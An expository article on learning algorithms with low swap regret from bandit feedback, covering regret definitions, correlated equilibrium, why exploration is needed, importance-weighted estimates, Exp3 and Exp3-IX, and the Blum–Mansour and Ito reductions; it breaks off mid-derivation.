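# Learning without swap regret from bandit feedback, and the cost of exploration

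## What is swap regret, and what must an agent see to measure it?

Swap regret measures how much a decision-maker who repeatedly faces the same choice could have gained by revising its choices according to a fixed rule. The idea comes from game theory and online learning, the branch of computer science that studies sequences of decisions in an unknown environment. Blum and Mansour (2007), who named the measure in *From External to Internal Regret*, illustrated it with a complaint an investor might hear: "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead." An investor has low swap regret if the missed gains described by such complaints, one for each stock bought, add up to very little.

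The subject matters in practice because software now makes many such choices. Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that sellers on Airbnb, eBay and Amazon all use algorithms, and that economists need a standard of competence for these algorithms that is weaker than full rationality. Hartline proposes requiring that regret vanish over time, which an algorithm can achieve without knowing anything about the market beforehand.

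### The decision problem and three kinds of regret

In each of T rounds, an agent picks one of N actions. The environment assigns each action a utility (or payoff) between 0 and 1 that measures how good its outcome is in that round, and the agent receives the utility of the action it picked. The counterfactual utility of any other action is what the agent would have received by picking it in the same round, with everything else held fixed. Many papers use losses instead, where a loss is 1 minus the utility.

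In round $t$, the agent takes action $a_t$, and each action $b$ has utility $u_t(b)$. The agent usually draws $a_t$ at random from a probability distribution $p_t$, which it can change from round to round. It needs the randomness because, as Hartline shows, an environment that can predict the agent's choice can assign utility 0 to that action and 1 to every other. The agent then gets no utility, while some single action would have given utility 1 in at least half the rounds.

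One sum is enough to define all the regrets, and *On Local Regret*, a paper from 2012, uses it as the building block. For two actions a and b, let

$$G(a,b)=\sum_{t:\,a_t=a}\bigl(u_t(b)-u_t(a)\bigr)$$

be the utility the agent would have gained by playing b in exactly those rounds where it played a. Then

$$\text{external regret}=\max_b\sum_a G(a,b)$$

$$\text{internal regret}=\max_{a,b}\,G(a,b)$$

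$$\text{swap regret}=\sum_a\max_b\,G(a,b)$$

External regret compares the agent with the best single action, played in every round. Internal regret allows one action to be replaced with one other and leaves the rest of the agent's play unchanged. Swap regret allows every action to be replaced at once, each with the action that would have done best in the rounds where the agent used it. An action that needs no replacement contributes nothing, since b may equal a and $G(a,a)=0$. An algorithm is no-swap-regret if its swap regret divided by T tends to zero whatever the environment does.

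The order among these quantities follows from the formulas. A single replacement is one of the rules that swap regret considers, and swap regret is a sum of N terms, none of which exceeds the internal regret. Hence

$$\text{internal regret}\;\le\;\text{swap regret}\;\le\;N\times\text{internal regret}.$$

Replacing every action with the same fixed action is also a replacement rule, so external regret never exceeds swap regret. With ten actions there are ten billion possible replacement rules, but the best replacement for each action can be found separately, so 90 pairwise sums are enough to find the best rule.

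The factor N matters when there are many actions. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, point out that an agent who plays uniformly at random, and learns nothing, already has internal regret of at most about T/N, because it uses each action in only about T/N rounds. With a thousand actions that is 0.001 per round, a figure that looks excellent and means very little. Swap regret adds up the thousand small complaints. (The names are less settled than the formulas. Peng and Rubinstein found three different definitions of internal regret in the older literature, and Hartline uses the term as a synonym for swap regret.)

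### Ten rounds, seen and unseen

Suppose an agent has three actions, A, B and C, and plays A for five rounds and then B for five. The utilities in each round are these:

| Rounds | Agent plays | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6–10 | B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent earns 5 in total. Playing A throughout would have earned 2.5, B the same, and C 5, so the external regret is 0. But C was worth twice as much as A in every round where the agent played A. Replacing A with C in those rounds and leaving B alone would have gained 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the swap regret is 2.5, or 0.25 per round. External regret does not capture this because playing C in all ten rounds loses in the second half what it gains in the first.

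Here internal and swap regret are equal because only one replacement increases the total reward. If A had given a reward of 1 instead of 0 in rounds 6–10, replacing B with A would have gained another 2.5. Internal regret would have stayed at 2.5, while swap regret would have doubled to 5.

This arithmetic used the whole table. An agent with full information sees the whole table, because it learns the utility of every action after each round. Under bandit feedback, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), it learns only the utility of the action it chose. Blum and Mansour's textbook chapter *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* gives the example of driving to work, where you find out how long your own route took but not how long another would have taken that morning.

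If the agent sees only the rewards of the actions it chose, it sees ten rewards of 0.5. It would have seen the same ten rewards if C's reward had been 0 in every round, in which case its swap regret would have been 0. The agent therefore can't determine from its observations whether its regret is 2.5 or 0.

$G(a,b)$ compares two totals over the same rounds, the reward from $a$ and the reward $b$ would have given, but bandit feedback supplies only the first. The agent cannot replace the missing total with observations of $b$ from another period. If it had tried C once in rounds 6–10, it would have seen a 0 and might have dismissed C, although C was the best action throughout the first half. The agent needs some evidence about C from the rounds in which it favours A, so it must explore, which means choosing an action partly to learn from its outcome.

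An agent can sometimes work out the payoffs of actions it didn't take, even though it never observes them. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) describes a procedure for repeated games in which each player knows its own payoff table and sees what all the others do. The player can look up the payoff C would have given against the others' moves, so it has full information in effect. A driver could do the same if they knew how travel time depends on traffic and saw the traffic on every road. In most bandit problems, the agent has no such table and can't see the others' moves. In the harder setting of partial monitoring, it may not even see its own payoff.

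### Correlated equilibrium

Much of the interest in swap regret comes from its link to correlated equilibrium when several agents all have little swap regret. Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator draws one action for each player from a joint distribution that everybody knows, and privately tells each player only that player's action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the recommendation when the others follow theirs. It is an ε-correlated equilibrium if departing can gain a player at most ε on average. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are statistically independent.

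The record of a repeated game can take the mediator's place if we treat the frequency of each combination of actions as the joint distribution. Being told to play A then corresponds to the rounds in which the player played A, and the gain from switching to C is the average gain from having replaced A by C in those rounds. The player's incentive to disobey the imaginary mediator therefore equals its swap regret per round. Blum and Mansour state that if every player's swap regret over T rounds is at most R, the record of play is an R/T-correlated equilibrium.

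Foster and Vohra found the first learning procedure with this property in 1997. Hart and Mas-Colell gave a simple one, which they call regret-matching. A player looks at its last action and switches to each alternative with a probability proportional to its average regret for not having used that alternative in its place. Otherwise it repeats the action. If every player does this, the record of play converges with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria, though it may wander among them without settling on one. Hart and Mas-Colell also proved the converse, that play approaches the set only if all these regrets vanish.

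Low external regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a player cannot gain by ignoring the mediator and committing to one action, but may gain by hearing the mediator's recommendation before choosing an action. Hartline gives an example from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. The mediator tells one player to play Scissors and the other to play Paper, and tosses a coin to decide who gets which. Each player breaks even on average, and no fixed action does better, so external regret is 0. Yet a player who is told "Paper" knows that the opponent has been told "Scissors", and should play Rock instead. Players who can learn seem unlikely to accept this arrangement for long. Their swap regret is positive, because it counts what they would have gained by playing Rock whenever they were told "Paper".

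The same idea has an older use in forecasting. If it rains on 40% of the days for which a forecaster announced a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster has regret for not announcing 40% on those days. A forecaster with no such regret is calibrated.

### Environments that react

An oblivious adversary is an environment that fixes all the utilities in advance, in whatever way is worst for the agent. An adaptive adversary can choose each round's utilities based on the agent's past actions, as a competitor or a customer would. The term "adversary" means that the guarantee must hold in the worst case, not that the environment is hostile.

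Against an adaptive adversary, regret is still well defined, but it may not measure what the agent would have gained by playing differently. In the ten-round example, the claim that C would have gained 2.5 assumes that the environment would have behaved the same way. If the environment reacts, playing C in round 1 might have changed C's reward in round 2. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) describes this problem for external regret and finds that it also applies to regret based on replacement rules. The paper develops an alternative, policy regret, which accounts for how the environment would have responded to the replacement actions. Swap regret does not account for this, so an agent with low swap regret against a responsive opponent might still have earned more by steering the opponent's behavior.

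### The best swap on average, or the best swap after the fact

One more choice hides in the definition, and published bounds differ on it. Because the agent randomises, its swap regret varies from run to run, and a theorem has to summarise it by an expectation. The question is when to pick the best replacement rule $\phi$, which assigns a substitute $\phi(a)$ to each action a. Writing $R(\phi)$ for the total gain from rule $\phi$ in a given run, the two candidates are

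$$\max_\phi\,\mathbb{E}\,R(\phi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\,\max_\phi R(\phi).$$

Taking the maximum outside the expectation means choosing one rule for all possible runs, while taking it inside means choosing the best rule for each run after seeing the random draws. The value with the maximum inside is therefore always at least as large.

Taking the maximum over swap rules outside the expectation can give a different value from taking it inside, even with only two rounds. Suppose one action pays 1 and then 0, the other pays 0 and then 1, and the agent chooses between them by tossing a fair coin each round. Any swap rule fixed in advance gains nothing on average, so the maximum outside the expectation gives 0. But in one of the four equally likely outcomes, the agent picks the worse action in both rounds, and exchanging the two actions would have gained 2. No swap helps in the other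 three, so the maximum inside the expectation gives 2 × ¼ = 0.5.

If the pattern repeats and the agent tosses a new coin every round, this kind of bad luck shrinks relative to T, but it doesn't always shrink. Suppose the agent tosses a single coin at the start, and then alternates either in step with the winning action or out of step with it. Half of all runs are perfect and half earn nothing. With the maximum outside the expectation, the regret is still 0, because every rule that gains reward in the bad runs loses as much in the good ones, whereas with the maximum inside, the regret is T/2.

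These environments are oblivious. Blum and Mansour remark, as do Peng and Rubinstein, that against an oblivious adversary, regret computed from the agent's probabilities is equivalent to regret computed from its actual draws. This is true for any single rule fixed beforehand, but not for the best rule picked afterwards.

Blum and Mansour's bandit guarantee has the maximum outside the expectation. Their lower bound, a proof that no algorithm can guarantee regret below a certain amount, has it inside and assumes an adaptive adversary. Ito's *A Tight Lower Bound and Efficient Reduction for Swap Regret* also has it inside for the lower bound, though the paper's general definition of expected regret has it outside. Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits*, use the maximum outside and an oblivious adversary, and note that an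 earlier bandit result used the stronger notion. An upper bound and a lower bound that seem to match may therefore concern different quantities.

That earlier result is from *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023). Its main theorems, like those of Peng and Rubinstein, use yet another convention, which scores the distribution $p_t$ itself, weighting each action by its probability, so that the random draw doesn't affect the score. With full information, an agent scored on its actual draws needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to N to bring its swap regret per round below a fixed target, as Dagan and colleagues explain, while an agent scored on its distributions needs only a number polynomial in the logarithm of N.

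Which version to use depends on whether one wants a result about the players' mixed strategies or about the actions they actually took. Low regret on the distributions makes the average of the players' mixed strategies an approximate correlated equilibrium. Showing the same for the actions taken, which are all that a log file contains, requires low regret on the draws.

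## Why does an agent that sees only its own outcomes have to explore?

Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B. It knows that A pays 0.5 in every round, but it has never tried B, which pays either 0 in every round or 1 in every round. Playing A yields 0.5 in both cases, so the agent can't learn what B pays without trying it. After T rounds of playing only A, its regret is 0 if B pays 0 and T/2 if B pays 1. External and swap regret are equal here because the agent has used only one action. Trying B once would have shown the agent which case it was in, and would have lowered its total payoff by at most 0.5.

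An agent that decides at random whether to try B has the same problem. Until it first tries B, it sees the same payoffs in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it would try B an average of $m$ times in the first world, the probability that it ever tries B is at most $m$ in either world, and its expected regret in the second world is at least $(1-m)T/2$. If $m$ is less than 1/2, that regret is more than $T/4$, however long the run is.

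### Noise and change

One trial is enough only because B's payoff never varies. Suppose instead that B's payoff is randomly 0 or 1, with an average that is above or below 0.5 by a gap of Δ. After $n$ trials, the agent's estimate of that average has a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt n$. This falls to half the gap after about 1/Δ² trials, and the agent will then usually judge correctly whether B is better than A. The agent needs about 100 trials for a gap of 0.1 and about 10,000 for a gap of 0.01.

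If B is the worse action, the agent loses Δ on each of these roughly 1/Δ² trials, or about 1/Δ altogether. If B is better and the agent ignores it, the agent loses ΔT. Over a million rounds with a gap of 0.01, the agent loses about 100 by trying a worse B and 10,000 by ignoring a better one. With a gap of 0.001, both losses are about 1,000, and the trials would take up the entire run. The agent can't detect smaller gaps in time, but it doesn't lose much by missing them. The hardest gap is therefore about 1/√T, and it leads to regret on the order of √T.

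With N actions, the same reasoning gives √(NT). Krishnamurthy (2017) sketches the proof in the course notes *Lecture 17*. One action gives a reward of 1 slightly more than half the time, the others do so exactly half the time, and the agent doesn't know which action is better. It can try each action only about T/N times, so it can't detect an advantage smaller than about √(N/T). It loses about that much per round, which adds up to about √(NT) over T rounds. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that this bound holds for every algorithm. Regret grows only logarithmically with T in older results, but those results assume that the reward distributions stay fixed as T grows, so any gap eventually becomes easy to detect, whereas Auer and colleagues let the distributions depend on T.

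When payoffs change over time, even thorough testing at the start isn't enough. B's payoff may be 0 in the first half of the run and 1 in the second. An agent that gives up on B after a thousand trials can't tell whether its payoff has since risen. Auer and colleagues say their algorithm keeps trying every action throughout the run because an agent that drops an action after low early rewards will miss any high rewards that come later.

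### Estimating payoffs the agent did not see

Occasional trials produce a few scattered observations, and the agent has to turn them into an estimate of what each action would have paid in every round. The standard method is importance weighting, which divides an observed utility by the probability of having chosen that action:

$$\hat u_t(a)=\begin{cases}u_t(a)/p_t(a)&\text{if } a_t=a,\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

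The agent knows $p_t(a)$ because it set the probability itself. The estimate looks crude, since it puts the utility of every unchosen action at 0, but it is right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat u_t(a)=p_t(a)\cdot\frac{u_t(a)}{p_t(a)}+\bigl(1-p_t(a)\bigr)\cdot 0=u_t(a).$$

Statisticians use the same device to estimate the effects of treatments, under the name of inverse propensity scoring.

The price is variance. Squaring the estimate before averaging gives $u_t(a)^2/p_t(a)$, so the variance is

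$$\operatorname{Var}\hat u_t(a)=u_t(a)^2\left(\frac{1}{p_t(a)}-1\right).$$

For an action with utility 1, the variance of the estimate is 9 if the agent chooses the action with probability 0.1 and 99 if the probability is 0.01. In the second case, the estimate is 100 about once in a hundred rounds and 0 otherwise, although the true utility is always 1.

Averaging over many rounds improves the estimate, but only as fast as the agent accumulates real trials of the action. To estimate this utility with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent needs 900 rounds if it plays the action with probability 0.1, and 9,900 rounds if it plays it with probability 0.01. In both cases it tries the action between 90 and 100 times. Importance weighting lets the agent combine observations it made with different probabilities, but it doesn't make each observation more informative.

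A different formula wouldn't help much, because any estimate that is right on average, whatever the payoffs, must equal this one plus a term that averages to zero. If the probability is 0, no such estimate exists. One remedy is to play a uniformly random action in a small fraction ε of rounds. Hartline shows that this keeps every estimate below N/ε, but with a larger ε the agent spends more rounds on actions it has reason to think are bad.

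### The rounds in which the agent played something else

To estimate its external regret, the agent needs to know the total reward it would have received by playing action B in every round. Estimating swap regret requires B's total reward over only the rounds where the agent played action A, and it cannot observe B's reward in any of those rounds.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2001), in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, solved this for a player who knows only its own set of actions and the payoffs it has received. The player doesn't know its own payoff table, or even how many other players there are. But if it chooses at random, the rounds in which it happened to play B can stand in for rounds in which it might equally have played A. Suppose that in some round it had a 90% chance of playing A and a 10% chance of playing B, and it drew B. In rounds like this one it plays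 A nine times as often as B, so the observation should count nine times. In general the weight is $p_t(a)/p_t(b)$, and the estimated gain from replacing $a$ with $b$ is

$$\hat G(a,b)=\sum_{t:\,a_t=b}\frac{p_t(a)}{p_t(b)}\,u_t(b)\;-\sum_{t:\,a_t=a}u_t(a).$$

The agent can compute every term in the estimate. The estimate is right on average, because a round's expected contribution to the first sum is $p_t(b)\cdot\frac{p_t(a)}{p_t(b)}\cdot u_t(b)=p_t(a)\,u_t(b)$, the expected payoff of playing $b$ whenever the agent would have played $a$. Hart and Mas-Colell divide the total by the number of rounds and call the result the modified regret.

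In the earlier ten-round example, action C paid 1 in the first five rounds, when the agent favoured A, and 0 in the last five, when it favoured B. Suppose the agent plays its favourite with probability 0.8 and each of the other two actions with probability 0.1. If it tries C in the first half, the observation has a weight of 8, so it adds 8 to the estimated value of C in the rounds when the agent favoured A. If it tries C in the second half, the weight is only 1 because the agent rarely plays A there, and the bad result isn't evidence against C in the first half. On average, the estimated gain from replacing A with C is 2, which is correct for this agent. But the estimate from a single ten-round run is nearly useless, because the agent has a 59% chance of never trying C in the first half.

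The rest of the procedure resembles the same two authors' regret-matching, but uses these estimates instead of regrets computed from a payoff table. It also adds a tremble. In round $t$, with probability $\delta/t^{\gamma}$, the player ignores its regrets and picks an action uniformly at random.

The tremble keeps every action's probability above zero. A player who knows its payoff table can stop playing an unattractive action, because it can still look up what the action would have paid. A player who sees only its own outcomes would learn nothing more about that action, and computing the weight $p_t(a)/p_t(b)$ would require dividing by zero. The trembles become rarer with time, but the convergence proof requires γ to be below 1/4 so that they don't fade too quickly. If all players follow the procedure, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

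With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the agent trembles about 7,900 times in a million rounds, or less than 1% of the time. But the tremble rate falls slowly, taking 100,000 times as many rounds to drop to a tenth of its current value.

These random plays themselves add to swap regret. Suppose one of ten actions always gives a reward of 1 and the rest always give 0. About 7,100 of the 7,900 random plays land on a bad action, and each adds 1 to the swap regret, because replacing the bad action with the good one is an allowed swap. An algorithm can therefore have vanishing swap regret only if the share of rounds it spends on clearly inferior actions also vanishes.

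Under external regret, unlike swap regret, an agent's gains can offset the losses from trying other actions. In the ten-round example, an agent that plays C for the first five rounds and B for the last five earns 7.5, while the best single action earns 5, so its external regret is −2.5. If it tries A in round 7, it loses 0.5, and its external regret is still negative, at −2. But its swap regret rises from 0 to 0.5, because replacing A with B would have recovered the loss. Swap regret is a sum of terms that are never negative, one for each action, so gains from one action can't offset losses from trying another.

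Not every trial increases swap regret. If the agent had tried C in round 7 instead of A, it would also have lost 0.5, but its swap regret would have stayed at 0, because a replacement rule must treat all plays of C alike and C was the right choice in the first half. Trials therefore show up most clearly in swap regret when the agent has no other use for the action it tries.

### Does exploration have to be deliberate?

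The tremble is a form of explicit exploration, in which the agent plays at random in some rounds regardless of what it has learned. Auer and colleagues built the same feature into Exp3, whose name stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Exp3 keeps a weight for each action. In each round, it chooses uniformly at random with a small probability λ, and otherwise chooses actions in proportion to their weights. It then computes the importance-weighted estimate and multiplies the chosen action's weight by $\exp(\lambda\hat u_t/N)$. With ten actions and a million rounds, the recommended λ is about 0.0037, so Exp3 plays uniformly in about 3,700 rounds. Its expected external regret is at most $2.63\sqrt{TN\ln N}$, or about 12,600.

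Exp3 does not need the uniform play. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) first analyses a version with uniform play by bounding the largest estimate that could occur, and obtains a regret bound of order $T^{3/4}$. It then drops the uniform play and, with a more careful analysis, obtains $\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$, or about 6,800 in the same example. Krishnamurthy derives the same bound.

The careful analysis works because an unreliable estimate does little harm if the agent rarely acts on it. If action $a$ has loss $\ell_t(a)$ and the agent plays it with probability $p_t(a)$, the average square of its loss estimate is $\ell_t(a)^2/p_t(a)$, which can be very large when $p_t(a)$ is small. The proof multiplies each such term by $p_t(a)$, leaving $\ell_t(a)^2$, so the sum over all actions is at most N, however small the probabilities are.

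This version of Exp3 also works with losses instead of utilities, which changes how the agent explores. If the agent estimates utilities, only the chosen action can gain weight, so an action that does well early may leave the others with little chance of being chosen. If it estimates losses, the chosen action can only lose weight. Each loss from the most likely action then makes all the others a little more likely, without a separate exploration rule. Only an action that never has a loss can remain the most likely indefinitely, and no other action could do better.

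These guarantees hold on average over the agent's random choices, but single runs can go badly. Suppose the agent chooses an action whose probability has dropped to one in a million, and the action has a loss of 0.4. The estimate for that round is 400,000. If this action then has a loss of 0 in every round, and the action the agent usually chooses has a loss of 1, the usual action's total estimated loss takes about 400,000 rounds to catch up. Until then, the agent almost never tries the better action. Pogodin and Lattimore (2019) proved that for a large class of algorithms using the standard estimates, the variance of the regret can be of order T², the largest order possible when losses are bounded.

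The average regret can stay low despite such disasters because other runs offset them, as described above. In those runs the agent switches at the right time, does better than any single action would have, and ends up with negative regret. Swap regret can't be offset this way if we choose the best replacement rule for each run after the fact, because it is then never negative.

Auer and colleagues guarded against bad runs by combining uniform play with a deliberate bias in the estimates. Researchers widely believed that any guarantee that holds with high probability required about √(NT) rounds of uniform play, or about 3,200 in the running example. If most actions are bad, uniform play keeps hurting the agent's results long after it has found the good ones.

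*Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) showed that this belief was wrong. Its algorithm, Exp3-IX, chooses actions strictly in proportion to their weights. It differs from the loss version of Exp3 only in its estimate, which is the observed loss divided by $p_t(a)+c$ instead of $p_t(a)$, where $c$ is a small constant. The estimate can never exceed $1/c$. With ten actions and a million rounds, the recommended $c$ is about 0.00034, and the disastrous estimate of 400,000 shrinks to about 1,200.

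The new estimate is no longer right on average, because it understates losses:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat\ell_t(a)=\ell_t(a)\cdot\frac{p_t(a)}{p_t(a)+c}.$$

The understatement is greatest for the actions that the agent chooses least often. These actions look better than they are, so the agent returns to them from time to time. Neu calls this implicit exploration. In the running example, his theorem puts the external regret below about 29,200 with 99% probability. This number is larger than the earlier ones because it covers all but the worst 1% of runs rather than the average.

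Neu also tested Exp3-IX on a simulated problem with ten actions and a million rounds. Eight actions had an average loss of 0.5, and a ninth averaged 0.4. The tenth averaged 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, so the agent had to notice that an action it had good reason to avoid had become the best. Over 50 runs and across a wide range of learning rates, Exp3-IX did much better than the version with uniform play and was less sensitive to its settings than plain Exp3. This is a single artificial problem, but it tests the case where giving up uniform play should be most dangerous.

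In several of his experiments, Neu found that his algorithms still chose every action roughly √T times, although nothing in their design required it. He left open whether every algorithm with a near-optimal guarantee must do so. He removed the separate schedule of random play, but the agent still has to keep sampling any action that might be the best, because the two-worlds argument applies to every algorithm. Under favourable assumptions about the environment, an agent that always takes the action that looks best can also learn, but a guarantee for all environments can't depend on those assumptions. The bounds for Exp3 and Exp3-IX concern external regret, and running N copies of such an algorithm extends them to swap regret.

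The agent has to see an action's payoff, but it doesn't always have to play the action to do so. Neu also considers problems in which one action reveals the losses of some others, as when a driver can see the traffic on a parallel road. The estimate then divides an action's observed loss by the probability of seeing it. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows as $\sqrt{\alpha T}$, where α is the size of the largest group of actions none of which reveals another. If every action reveals all the others, α is 1 and the agent has full information.

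In some problems, ordinary randomisation doesn't explore enough. In bandit linear optimisation, actions are points in a space and the loss is an unknown linear function of the point. Neu noted in 2015 that all known algorithms for this problem used explicit exploration, and that their guarantees depended heavily on how they distributed it among the actions. In notes from 2017, Krishnamurthy also recommended more intentional exploration for this problem.

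## How do algorithms reach low swap regret from bandit feedback?

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that the swap regret of their procedure vanishes over time but, as Blum and Mansour note, gave no explicit bound on how fast. Blum and Mansour's method, which has an explicit bound, combines N copies of an external-regret algorithm, such as Exp3, into a single no-swap-regret algorithm. Several later bandit algorithms build on this method.

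### One learner for each action

Swap regret has one term for each action, and each term is like external regret over only the rounds in which the agent played that action. One approach is therefore to give each action its own external-regret algorithm, or learner. The learner for action A would look for the best action in the rounds in which the agent plays A.

Put this simply, the plan is circular. If the agent hands a round to learner A and learner A recommends B, then the agent plays B, and the round counts towards B's term instead of A's. Blum and Mansour get around this by matching probabilities. In each round, with full information, the algorithm works as follows:

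1. Each learner $i$ proposes a probability distribution $q_i$ over the N actions.
2. The agent stacks these proposals as the rows of a matrix $Q$.
3. It finds a distribution $p$ that satisfies $p=pQ$, which means that $p(j)=\sum_i p(i)\,q_i(j)$ for every action $j$.
4. It draws its action from $p$.
5. It multiplies the utilities of all the actions by $p(i)$ and passes the result to learner $i$.

A suitable $p$ always exists. It is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between N states with the probabilities in $Q$. If the starting state has distribution $p$, so does the state after one jump. Hartline calls the method stationary delegation.

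Suppose there are two actions, A and B. Learner A proposes (0.7, 0.3) and learner B proposes (0.6, 0.4), so

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The condition for action A is $p(A)=0.7\,p(A)+0.6\,p(B)$, or $0.3\,p(A)=0.6\,p(B)$. The agent must therefore play A twice as often as B, which gives $p=(2/3,\,1/3)$.

The agent could also choose its action in two steps, by drawing a learner from $p$ and then an action from that learner's proposal. The four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

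| | Plays A | Plays B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows learner A | 7/15 | 3/15 | 10/15 |
| Follows learner B | 3/15 | 2/15 | 5/15 |
| Total | 10/15 | 5/15 | 1 |

The agent follows learner A with the same probability as it plays action A, and likewise for B. The learner it follows and the action it plays differ 40% of the time here, but the probabilities still match because learner A sends the agent to B as often as learner B sends it to A. Other ways of mixing the proposals lack this property. If the agent picked a learner by tossing a fair coin, it would follow learner A half the time but play A 65% of the time.

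### From N external regrets to one swap regret

Learner $i$ works with utilities that the agent has multiplied by $p(i)$, so its expected earnings in a round are $p(i)\sum_j q_i(j)\,u(j)$. Adding up all the learners gives

$$\sum_i p(i)\sum_j q_i(j)\,u(j)=\sum_j p(j)\,u(j),$$

because $pQ=p$. Together, the learners earn exactly the agent's own expected utility.

Now take any replacement rule $\phi$. If each learner's external regret is at most R, then learner $i$ earns at most R less than it would have earned by always recommending the single action $\phi(i)$:

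$$\sum_t p_t(i)\,u_t(\phi(i))-\sum_t p_t(i)\sum_j q_{t,i}(j)\,u_t(j)\le R.$$

Adding these N inequalities gives

$$\sum_t\sum_i p_t(i)\,u_t(\phi(i))-\sum_t\sum_j p_t(j)\,u_t(j)\le NR.$$

The first sum is what the agent would have earned under the rule $\phi$, and the second is what it earned. Since this holds for every rule, the agent's swap regret is at most NR.

The proof requires $p$ to be stationary. Suppose the agent instead played A with probability 0.65, as in the coin-toss version, and divided the feedback among the learners in the same proportions. The learners' total reward would then equal that of an agent that plays A with probability 0.665. If A always gave a reward of 1 and B always gave 0, the agent would receive 0.015 less per round than the learners' total. No learner's regret would include this loss, which would reach 15,000 over a million rounds if the proposals stayed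 the same.

The learners also need guarantees that hold in the worst case. Hartline points out that the reduction fails for algorithms that assume each round's payoffs come from one fixed distribution. Even if the environment's payoffs do, learner A's feedback doesn't, because the agent multiplies it by $p_t(A)$, which changes as the learners adjust their proposals.

With full information, good external-regret algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$, so the simplest bound on swap regret is $N\sqrt{T\log N}$. Blum and Mansour reduce this to $\sqrt{NT\log N}$ by using learners whose regret depends on the best action's total loss instead of the number of rounds. This helps because the $N$ learners share a single stream of losses, so their combined loss is at most $T$, not $NT$.

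### One payoff to divide among N learners

Under bandit feedback, the agent has only one number to pass on. If it plays action $k$ and receives utility $u$, Blum and Mansour give learner $i$ the share

$$\frac{p(i)\,q_i(k)}{p(k)}\,u.$$

If an agent first picks a learner to follow and then plays the action that learner chooses, the fraction is the probability that it picked learner $i$, given that it played $k$. These probabilities sum to 1 over the learners, so the shares add up to $u$.

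In the two-action example, suppose the agent draws B and receives a utility of 0.9. Learner A gets a fraction (2/3 × 0.3)/(1/3) = 0.6 of this, or 0.54, and learner B gets the remaining 0.36. Each learner then applies importance weighting, dividing its share by the probability it had proposed for B. Learner A's estimate is 0.54/0.3 = 1.8, and learner B's is 0.36/0.4 = 0.9. The correct value for learner A is B's utility multiplied by $p(A)$, or 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. Learner A's estimate is 1.8 in the third of rounds in which the agent plays B and 0 in the rest, so it is correct on average.

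If the learners use Exp3 with λ = 0.1, each multiplies its weight for B by $\exp(\lambda\times\text{estimate}/N)$, which is 1.094 for learner A and 1.046 for learner B. Their new proposals are about (0.683, 0.317) and (0.590, 0.410). The stationary distribution moves from (0.667, 0.333) to (0.651, 0.349), so the agent is slightly more likely to play B. Learner A's proposal changed more because the agent was playing A more often, so a better substitute for A would be worth more.

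This scheme doesn't work with every external-regret algorithm. Learner A proposed playing B with probability 0.3, but the agent played it with probability 1/3. A learner might even receive feedback about an action to which it had given zero probability. An ordinary external-regret guarantee assumes that the actions were drawn from the algorithm's own distribution, so Blum and Mansour need a stronger guarantee that holds despite the mismatch. Auer and colleagues' proof for Exp3 provides it.

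The resulting swap regret is of order $N\sqrt{NT\log N}$, which is N times the external regret of Exp3. This bound is loose because it counts each of the N learners as if it accounted for nearly all of the agent's play, which can be true of at most one of them because their shares add up to 1.

Gilles Stoltz removed the extra factor of √N in his 2005 doctoral thesis, giving a bound of order $N\sqrt{T\log N}$, but Ito lists the algorithm's running time as exponential in N. According to Blum and Mansour, a related method by Stoltz and Gábor Lugosi takes at least on the order of $N^N$ steps when applied directly to swap regret. There are $N^N$ replacement rules, or about $10^{26}$ for twenty actions. The method can run in polynomial time if it targets internal regret instead, but its swap-regret bound is then worse by a factor of √N.

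### Updating only one learner

Ito's 2020 algorithm runs in polynomial time and achieves a slightly better bound than Stoltz's. It keeps the N learners and the stationary distribution, but the agent first draws a learner $j$ from $p$ and then draws an action from $q_j$. Learner $j$ receives the entire payoff. The other learners receive nothing, and their round counters don't advance.

Suppose in the same example the agent draws learner A, plays B as a result, and again receives 0.9. Learner A's estimate is 0.9/0.3 = 3. With the same version of Exp3, its proposal becomes about (0.672, 0.328), while learner B's stays at (0.6, 0.4). The new stationary distribution is (0.647, 0.353).

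If the agent had reached B through learner B, learner B's estimate would have been 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and learner A would not have changed. Given that the agent played B, it followed learner A with probability 0.6 and learner B with probability 0.4. The average estimates are therefore 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for learner A and 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.9 for learner B, the same as in Blum and Mansour's version. Ito's updates are noisier, but each learner faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the actions played are the ones it proposed, so any bandit algorithm with a suitable external-regret bound can be used as a learner.

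To derive the bound, let $r(T)$ be the most external regret that a learner can have on average over T rounds. In round $t$, the agent follows learner $j_t$ and plays action $a_t$. Both have distribution $p_t$, so for any replacement rule $\phi$ fixed in advance, $u_t(\phi(a_t))$ and $u_t(\phi(j_t))$ have the same average. Hence

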